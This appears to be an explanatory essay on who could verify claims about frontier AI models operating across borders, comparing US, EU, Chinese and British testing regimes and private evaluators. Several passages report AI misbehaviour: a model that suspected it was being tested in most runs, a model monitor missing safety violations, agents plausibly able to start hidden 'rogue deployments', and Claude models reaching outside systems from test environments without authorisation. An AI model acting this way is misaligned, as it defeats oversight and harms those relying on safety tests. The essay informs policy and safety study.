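# Who should verify AI systems that operate across borders?

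## What does verifying an AI system mean, and why do borders complicate it?

Verification of an AI system means checking whether a claim about the system, or about the company that built it, is true, with evidence that the company does not control. A developer might claim that its model cannot help an amateur make a pathogen, that it ran the safety tests it had promised, or that it trained the model with no more than a certain amount of computing power. The body that checks such a claim and states the result is the verifier. (Technical papers often call the party making the claim the prover.)

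Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them, and people use them nearly everywhere. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, argues that a trusted way to check claims about such models could lower the risk of an arms race between major powers. There is not yet an organization whose checks every state accepts.

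The subject reached heads of government in late 2026. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree on a compact with four guardrails. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes one of them as letting independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks. The announcement does not specify who would appoint the experts or what would happen if two groups of experts disagreed.

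### Five jobs

Calls for an "AI verifier" usually combine several jobs. Suppose a rule forbids a model from giving an untrained user working help with making a nerve agent. For the rule to have any effect, somebody has to do each of the following.

1. Set the standard: decide how much help is too much, and who counts as untrained.
2. Test: put the model through a set of tasks and report what it did. Such a test of what a model can do, or tends to do, is an evaluation.
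3. Certify: compare the results with the standard and sign a statement that the model meets it.
4. Enforce: fine the developer or take the model off the market if it falls short.
5. Settle disputes: rule on the matter when the developer objects that the questions were unrealistic, or when two laboratories report different results.

In practice, a body may do some of these jobs and not others. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests advanced models extensively but does not make rules. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes it as "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The institute also cannot require developers to give it access to their models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model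 access as one gap in the British arrangements, and lists independent verification, the power to stop a developer, and redress for harm as separate gaps. The institute therefore depends on developers' consent, and can lose access the week after it reports something unwelcome. Giving it the power to levy fines would solve that problem, but developers would probably then volunteer less.

People most often confuse testing with certifying. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, distinguish the two by reproducibility. A developer runs its own tests to improve its product and can design them however it likes. A test used for certification has to work on another company's model and give the same result in another laboratory, so standards bodies must first agree on the method and validate it. A certificate can also carry legal force that a test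 result lacks. Under the European Union's AI Act, some high-risk systems need a positive assessment from an outside "notified body" before the maker may affix the CE mark.

### Who does the checking

The same standards tradition classifies checks by the checker's relation to the product. In a first-party check, the supplier examines its own product. In a second-party check, someone with a user's interest in the product examines it, such as a bank testing a model before buying it. In a third-party check, an independent body does so. Under the international standards that Kuch and Kirmes describe, only an accredited third party may certify. Accreditation is a formal finding that a testing or auditing body is competent and impartial.

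The safety results that a developer publishes with a new model are first-party checks. They may be careful and honest, and the AI Act accepts a supplier's own declaration for some high-risk systems. But the developer controls the evidence, so by the definition above the results are claims that still need to be verified. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise holds that the self-reporting governments have begun to require does not replace outside oversight.

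Governments don't fit neatly into this scheme. A state institute that tests a domestic company's model is formally a third party. But the same state may also buy the model for its ministries, which makes it a second party, and it collects taxes from the company. Whether the institute counts as independent depends largely on which country the person judging it is in. An American finding about an American model may satisfy a customer in Ohio but not an official in Nairobi or Beijing, even if the testers did identical work for both.

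### What a verifier can check, and with what evidence

The evidence for a claim about a model's capabilities is its performance on tasks, preferably compared with that of people. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology. High scores are more informative than low ones, because testers may have failed to draw out an ability the model has.

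Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from using its abilities harmfully, and testers check them by attacking them. This takes much more access than an ordinary customer has. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent using versions of the models built only to be helpful and the written reasoning of the safety monitor. The institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI fixed the products in response. A tester limited to the public interface would have worked much more slowly and could not have seen the monitor's reasoning.

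Checking a developer's practices requires an audit, which examines whether an organisation's conduct and records match a stated standard. Published company frameworks can now serve as that standard. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks describing the tests and precautions they intend to adopt as their models improve. The auditor needs internal records and access to staff, and it helps if the law protects employees who contradict the official account. Nobody can yet measure a large neural network directly against agreed thresholds, so Kuch and Kirmes call certification of the company's management "the only trust anchor available" for such systems. But this certification assesses the organisation, and a well-run company can still build a model that misbehaves.

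Computing power is physical, which makes it the easiest of these things to count. Large training runs need large data centres, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that a single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. The Board thinks verifiers could establish now or soon how much computing power a developer has, where it is, and how much is used for training rather than running finished models. The evidence would be chip inventories, energy use and tamper-resistant logs, none of which would show whether the resulting model is dangerous.

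Verifying compliance with an agreement draws on all of the above. Suppose two states promise not to train any model above a certain size. The verifier must confirm the figures for the sites they declare, which is manageable, and must also rule out undeclared sites, which is harder. The Board points out that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction to get around checks that depend on tracking where the hardware is.

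### A true claim and a safe model

Suppose a developer reports that its model failed 95 percent of the tasks in a bioweapons test, and a verifier repeats the test and gets the same figure. This confirms the developer's claim, but it doesn't establish that the model is safe. Repeating the test doesn't show whether the tasks resemble what a real attacker would ask for, whether the testers tried hard enough, or whether the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

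The AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, is now worried about the limits of present methods. On 29 November 2026 its heads, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote in a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems (reported in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

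The institute's evidence includes its evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. Faisal reports that in 85 percent of runs the model suspected it was being tested. The testers had tried to disguise the tests, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post on the letter. A verifier who relies on test results has to assume that a model behaves the same way in tests and in ordinary use. The figure removes the usual reason for that assumption, though it does not prove that Astra behaved better because of its suspicion.

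Better instruments might help. Osborne and Barez (2026) call the need for them urgent in *Flying blind into the AI age*, and Kuch and Kirmes want agreed measures even for something as basic as when a model counts as "robust". Until those exist, a certificate can honestly report only how one version of a model performed on specific tests on a specific date.

### One model, five countries

The difficulties described so far would arise within a single country. A hypothetical developer illustrates what borders add. It is incorporated in the United States, trains its model in a data centre in a Gulf state, serves the finished model from Ireland and sells it in Kenya. Later it releases an open-weight version, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and a Brazilian firm modifies that version. The table follows the general rule that a state governs companies formed under its law, activity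 on its territory and sales in its market, though statutes vary.

| Step | Who has legal authority | Who has physical access | Who bears the harm if things go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation in the United States | The United States, as home state | US authorities, to offices, staff and records | Americans, and users everywhere else |
| Training in the Gulf | The Gulf state over the site; the United States over the developer | The data-centre operator and the Gulf state | Anyone the model later reaches, or anyone a thief uses it against |
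| Serving from Ireland | Ireland and the European Union | The operator of the Irish servers and Irish authorities | Customers in every country the servers supply |
| Sale in Kenya | Kenya, over the sale and local resellers | Nobody in Kenya, beyond ordinary use of the service | Kenyan users and the people their decisions affect |
| Modification in Brazil | Brazil over the modifying firm; the United States over the original release | Anyone with a copy | Brazilians first, then people wherever the copy spreads |

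The developer might claim that it trained its model with a certain amount of computing power and ran its safety tests before using the model. The meters and chips are in the Gulf, while the test records and the people who ran the tests are in the United States, so an inspector with powers in only one of the two places can confirm only half of this claim. The developer may also have used the model for its own research long before any sale, when neither Ireland nor Kenya has a product to regulate. According to ai-monitor, the institute's letter describes companies using their most capable models internally for months before outside testers see them.

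Kenya shows the mismatch most clearly. It can forbid the sale, but it can test the model only as a customer could, so it cannot do the deep safeguard testing that the British institute did on GPT-5. A fine may be hard to collect if the developer has no office or assets in the country. In practice, Kenya must either rely on someone else's finding or do without one. Ireland is better placed because the servers are on its soil and it is part of the larger European market. But switching off the Irish servers would stop the service only until the developer moved it to another country.

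The arrangement also fails for the open-weight release, but for different reasons. The Brazilian firm's version is a new model that may have lost some of the original's safeguards, so a certificate for the original gives a buyer little information about it. The developer also cannot recall the original, which is why the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists stronger safeguards for irreversible release as a separate need. A check can prevent the release only if it happens beforehand, when the developer's home state is the only state with clear authority over the decision.

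### Three questions inside "ultimate verifier"

The Irish authorities might test the model and find that it fails, while American testers find that it passes. People who ask for an ultimate verifier want someone to settle such disagreements, but they could be asking for any of three different things.

For Kenya, the question is whose finding others accept. A country without access or laboratories needs a result it can adopt without repeating the work, so it treats the supplying body's finding as final. Acceptance can rest on a treaty, commercial habit or reputation alone, and some countries may accept a verifier that others do not.

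When the Irish and American testers disagree, somebody has to find out why and decide which result stands. The testers may have used different versions of the model, asked different questions or applied different thresholds. Whoever settles the disagreement needs authority over both sides, or their consent. A panel that can read both sets of records and order a retest might be enough, so the body does not necessarily need its own laboratory.

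Verifiers are usually checked through accreditation. In the system that Kuch and Kirmes describe, accreditation bodies examine whether certifiers are competent, impartial and consistent, and in Europe those bodies get their authority from governments. For frontier models this examination is incomplete, because nobody can judge whether a laboratory measures robustness correctly until there is an agreed measure of robustness. A verifier may also use an AI model as a reviewer, and somebody would need to test that model first. Faisal reports that the AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra review transcripts of another model's behaviour, and that Astra missed known safety violations in 19 percent of them, and in 51 percent when it could also read the other model's written reasoning.

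## Can a single government verify systems that operate in many countries?

Two kinds of government have a claim to verify an AI system that operates in many countries. The developer's home government can use its law to get access to the company's staff, records and unreleased models. The government of a country where people buy or use the model can make a check a condition of access to its market. The United States is currently the most important home country, and the European Union has the most developed law for foreign models. China is home to leading developers but regulates them mainly through its domestic market. Britain has little power of either kind, but its AI Security Institute has tested many of the leading models.

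### How the United States tests its own companies' models

The American testing body is a small unit of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 has officially been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI cannot make developers submit their models, so it works through agreements with them. The first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST.

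Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A finished model may refuse to explain how to break into a network even when it could, and the testers want to find out what someone could obtain by stealing the model or getting around its refusals. Specialists from other agencies can join in through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where a weapons expert can ask questions that nobody could put in a public benchmark. The developer may change its product in response to the findings, but doesn't have to.

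A second arrangement came a month later, on 2 June, when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which deals with one danger, cyberattack. Under the order, agencies must build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Public release comes after that, although news reports usually describe the access period as 30 days before public release.

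Trump's AI executive order rules out compulsory licensing. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, and the White House abandoned that draft after industry complained, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

The order left the practical details to a framework, which officials finished by their deadline of 1 August. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen those details before a White House briefing on 4 August. Companies that were not invited had to decide whether to join a scheme they could not read. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that it was still secret on 10 September.

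The American system is also less voluntary than it is described. In late June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved the partners one by one, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In the article, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the American approach a "soft compliance" system, because a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

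On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

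No state of use could have removed a model from every country within about a day. This is the best evidence for the home state's claim, but relying on that claim is risky because the letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but a British or Kenyan official who wanted to know whether Fable 5 was dangerous had only the company's account and an unexplained directive.

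### What other countries learn from the American tests

A single government can verify very little at present. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By November, the center was still not publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

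One exception was a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which CAISI and the British institute published on 23 July. One benchmark in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a model a known software vulnerability and measures whether it can build a working attack from it. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The American models are unnamed, so a foreign government could learn that some of them were much better at hacking than Kimi K3, but not which ones.

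A government looks bad when it publishes its rival's score during a pause on reports. The explanation may be innocent, since the American companies hand over unreleased models under confidentiality terms, but the effect on other countries is the same.

A foreign government can see only whether an American model is released, which is weak evidence of how it performed in testing. Approval is not a legal condition of release, so a model may reach the market after passing its tests, after failing some of them, or without being tested. The benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot work out how close a model came to the threshold. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not mention foreign governments. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

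Some of this secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of which attacks a model can carry out is useful to attackers, and a developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass them. In a letter to Trump, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations accept that the government may have to withhold parts of the framework, but ask for its standards, requirements, structure and operating details. The signatories, who range from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, argue that a framework known only to the largest companies favours those companies, and that Congress cannot write good law on AI without reading it. They are concerned with Americans, but the problem is worse for foreign users, who have no representatives in Congress to ask questions for them.

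### The European Union's power over foreign developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. A developer based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it for regulators to deal with.

The Act places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties apply even if the developer releases the weights openly.

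The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises them, and the Commission's powers build on one another:

- It can demand documents and information from the developer.
- If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the programming interface or by deeper means, including the source code.
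- It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation is one of the grounds for a fine.

On paper, this is the power that CAISI and the British institute lack. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion for refusing evaluators access.

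Under the Act, the duties began on 2 August 2025, though models already on sale before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Before it can fine a company, the Commission has to gather evidence, send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine or change its amount. The powers have been in force for only four months, which is too short a time to show how well they work against a large American developer that resists.

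The Act has two gaps that more time will not close. It does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. During that period the AI Office has no clear right to examine the model, while the home government may already be testing it. The Act also excludes all military and national security uses.

The second is a possible conflict of laws. The American directive of 12 June barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 wherever they were, so its wording covered the AI Office's European staff and the experts they might appoint. The Commission could not order an evaluation in June, but now it can. If the United States issued a similar directive today, the developer could face a European demand for access and an American prohibition on granting it. It would probably obey the American government, which could prosecute its executives. The EU could then fine the company for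 a decision made in Washington, but the evaluators would still have no model to test.

Other countries get only a limited benefit from the European system, because the Act requires the Commission to keep the information it obtains confidential. The Commission can share confidential material with another country's regulators only under a confidentiality arrangement with that country. A Kenyan regulator, for example, would need such an arrangement before it could read a European evaluation that the Commission had not published.

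### China's registration system

China checks more AI services before launch than either the United States or the EU. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, cover services for the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, including ordinary chatbots, need a security assessment and a registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can require the provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked.

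The assessment is unusually concrete. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document, TC260-003, under which a provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second, so a provider cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

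By the end of 2024, China's regulator had registered 302 services. It publishes their names, so Chinese customers can check whether a chatbot has passed, which American customers cannot do.

The list has little value for anyone else because the test measures whether a chatbot suits Chinese law and politics. The first group of risks in TC260-003 is content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. A bank in São Paulo that wants to know whether the same model can break into its network would learn almost nothing from a pass.

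The Measures also exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they do not work as an export check. Although China hosts several of the world's leading developers, under this system it acts mainly as a state of use. It protects its own public from unwelcome output and leaves foreign governments to judge what Chinese models could do to people elsewhere.

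TC260-003 also instructed companies building on another company's foundation model to choose one that was already registered. This made it hard to offer a service based on an American model, regardless of the model's quality. A state of use can protect its own industry with such a safety check, and a foreign developer that fails it has good reason to wonder whether the aim was safety or protectionism.

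### Britain's institute, which relies on consent

The AI Security Institute has no statutory right to access models and no large market to use as leverage, but developers have let it test models before launch several times. It and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In the weeks before Fable 5 launched in 2026, the institute, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff attacked the model's safeguards. Anthropic puts their combined effort at thousands of hours. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, during this testing.

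Money partly explains this access. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. A developer that wants competent testers to attack its safeguards before criminals do has a practical reason to approach the British institute. The latest British budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, though the announcement does not give the institute's share.

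Consent proved fragile in September. On the 22nd, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and described it as the policy for every new frontier model. Formally, the Americans asked only to test first, not to exclude Britain permanently. But the models were already on sale when the news broke, so even a short wait was enough to prevent the institute from testing them before release.

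Kelly adds that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The arrangement continued, and by late November the institute had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Still, two companies had delayed the institute's access to their models because their home government asked them to, even though the institute has eight times CAISI's budget and is run by one of America's closest allies.

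This affects what Britain can offer other countries. On 30 November Andy Burnham opened the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to them, as part of his plan for a Manchester Compact, and offered developers independent evaluations. The Prime Minister's Office promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

This is a serious offer for a government without a laboratory. Britain can provide trained people, test methods and experience of how models behave under attack, but not access to an unreleased American model, because its own access depends on the developer agreeing and Washington not objecting. It is also unclear from the announcement whether a partner country would receive full results, a summary or only help with its own tests.

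### The home state's other interests

The United States has good reasons to test American models honestly, because its own hospitals, banks and military networks would be early targets of a model that could break into them. Foreign governments might therefore reasonably take an American warning seriously.

Reassurance from the American government is harder to rely on. The June order's stated aims include "global AI dominance", which the government pursues through the same companies it tests. The government is also a large customer of those companies, with military uses in mind, and these roles came into conflict in early 2026.

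Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "any lawful purpose", as quoted by Gizmodo. It designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that warns the government and its contractors against using a supplier.

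In August a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's, made under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

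This shows that the home state may punish a developer over a commercial disagreement while also holding the best evidence about how safe its models are, though it doesn't prove that anyone changed a test result. If CAISI announced that an Anthropic model was dangerous, foreign readers would have to ask whether the announcement was based on testing or motivated by the dispute. They would have similar reason to doubt a favourable report on a company that had just signed a military contract.

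If, as the majority reasoned, a developer's continuing influence over its model is a risk to the Pentagon, it must be a bigger risk to the defence ministry of an American ally, because the Pentagon can take the developer to an American court and a foreign ministry usually cannot. That ministry must also consider Washington's influence over the developer.

Distance between the testers and the politicians would help, but it has been shrinking. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, whose office made the September request about the British institute. CAISI has had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months, and the director before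 that lasted only days. Trump has also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

Some people quoted by the Associated Press think a unit close to the president may get more attention and money, both of which CAISI could use. But a larger, better-informed unit that answers to the White House would mostly be useful to the White House. A foreign government would get better evidence only if someone decided to share it, and it would have no more reason than before to think the sharing was impartial.

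### How far a market can reach

A state of use has different weaknesses. Its main threat is to close its market, which works only if the developer would rather comply than leave. In 2024 Meta did not license the versions of Llama 3.2 that could process images to companies or individuals based in the EU, after complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. Since even one of the world's largest markets can lose a product this way, the government of a smaller one has to be careful about what it demands.

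A legal right to evaluate a model does not give a regulator the experts to do it. The EU can hire independent experts, but the best of them may work for the developers, depend on developers' goodwill for other projects or hold an American security clearance that limits what they can discuss. A regulator also needs enough computing power to run difficult tests many times. Without such experts and computing power, it will end up reading the developer's own safety report and asking for clarification. This supervision is useful, but the developer still controls most of the evidence.

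Small states face the same problems with less bargaining power. Developers might not notice losing access to their markets, and few of these states have a specialist testing institute. They can still run narrower tests that are useful. For example, a health ministry that plans to buy a chatbot can test it in the languages its patients speak and on the illnesses they have, and refuse to buy it if it does badly. CAISI and the AI Office are unlikely to run that test for the ministry. An ordinary customer account is enough for this work, though not for deep testing of safeguards.

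The powers of the two kinds of state could complement each other. The home state can examine a model early, and a state with a large market can demand an explanation and impose a fine. At present they work against each other, as the September request showed.

### Models that no government can recall

The discussion so far applies only if somebody can still control the model after a bad result. This is true of a closed model, because it runs on servers that its developer controls or rents. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for the whole world because customers never had a copy. If a model's weights are open, an EU recall order can stop the developer from offering it but can't delete the copies people have already downloaded around the world.

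So the check has to come before release, but the American framework leaves a large gap by exempting open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The argument for the exemption is that open models are less capable than the best closed ones, so scarce testers should concentrate on the closed ones. Kimi K3's poor score against its American rivals in July supports the claim that open models are less capable. An American scheme also could not make Chinese companies wait, and burdening only American open models might push users toward Chinese ones.

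But the gap does not last. Moonshot presented a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and said it would publish the weights on 4 November. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model had already overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index of general ability. In early December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models. In cybersecurity, the subject of the American framework, the research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open models lagged by six to seven months.

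If those estimates are roughly right, a dangerous hacking ability that CAISI finds in a closed model this winter could be available in a downloadable model by next summer. The American tests would then have given defenders about half a year to repair their systems. That is valuable, and may be the best a national scheme can do, but it doesn't give the government control over who gets the ability.

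China's current rules would not close this gap either. Companies must register when they offer a service to the public in mainland China, and the questions they answer are mostly about output. The EU's duties would apply to Moonshot if it placed a model with systemic risk on the European market, but the Commission would have to enforce them after the weights had been released, against a company whose main assets are in China.

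Open weights give states access they otherwise lack to models used within their borders. A testing institute can download the model, remove its safeguards and examine its internal workings without asking the developer or the developer's government. The smallest states cannot afford the hardware. K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters, and even at half a byte each, they need 1.5 terabytes of fast memory, far more than one ordinary AI chip holds. A country that can buy or borrow the machines can learn more about this Chinese model than Britain could learn about Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. But once the weights are public, anyone who wants to misuse the model can get a copy too.

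## Can private evaluators do the job?

A private evaluator is a non-governmental company or non-profit organisation that tests AI models or audits their developers. At least one already sees more than most governments do. For a report published in the first half of 2026, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The European Union could not have compelled the companies to share the same material at the time, because its enforcement powers began only in August.

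Private bodies can pay more than a civil service, which matters because people who know how to test frontier models could also get jobs building them. They can open offices in several countries and run identical tests on American and Chinese models. Unlike governments, they also don't have militaries that may want to use the models they test. When the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over military use, CAISI, unlike the private evaluator METR, was part of the same government as the Pentagon.

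The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring wider expertise than a company's own reviewers. It also warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know. Private testers have this problem as much as public ones do.

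Private evaluators' independence from governments is also limited. An American directive like the one on Fable 5 would also cut off a private laboratory's foreign staff. The US government could also ask developers to withhold a model from a private evaluator abroad, as it did with the British institute in September.

There may not be enough evaluators either. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which covers any work to show that AI systems are trustworthy. Independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of that market. A firm that checks a bank's lending model for bias may not be able to test whether a frontier model would help someone make a pathogen.

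### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new official term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The text fills one page and bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its terms. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

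1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls must cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and must keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
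4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside evaluators, and makes sure the company acts on them.

Recent incidents prompted the clause about breaking into other systems. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into outside systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

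The accord creates no legal duties, though its text leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories differ on how much they have achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

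The third layer comes closest to verification, but it is narrow. The evaluator assesses whether a company's controls operate as the company intended, so a weak control that works as designed would pass. The findings go to the board committee, and the reported terms include no duty to publish them. A regulator in Brazil would see them only if the company chose to release them.

The accord also does not define who counts as independent. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) points out that it does not set qualifications for evaluators or rules for conflicts of interest either. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then reports favourably on them. A customer might take the report as an endorsement of the whole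 system.

The article discloses that Desai has a commercial interest in this argument. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and stricter rules about who may do the work would probably bring it customers. Her factual point is still easy to check against the text. Her remedy, which relies on the professional standards of the existing assurance industry, deserves more suspicion. She concedes that experience auditing company controls does not by itself qualify anyone to assess how a model behaves.

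### Licensed verification organisations

A more developed proposal would create independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the basic design, which Fathom has spent two years developing and promoting. A government decides what outcome a developer must achieve, and licensed private organisations test whether the developer has achieved it. The most detailed legal version is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a bipartisan draft that two members of Congress published for comment in June 2026. It would make verification compulsory for the largest developers.

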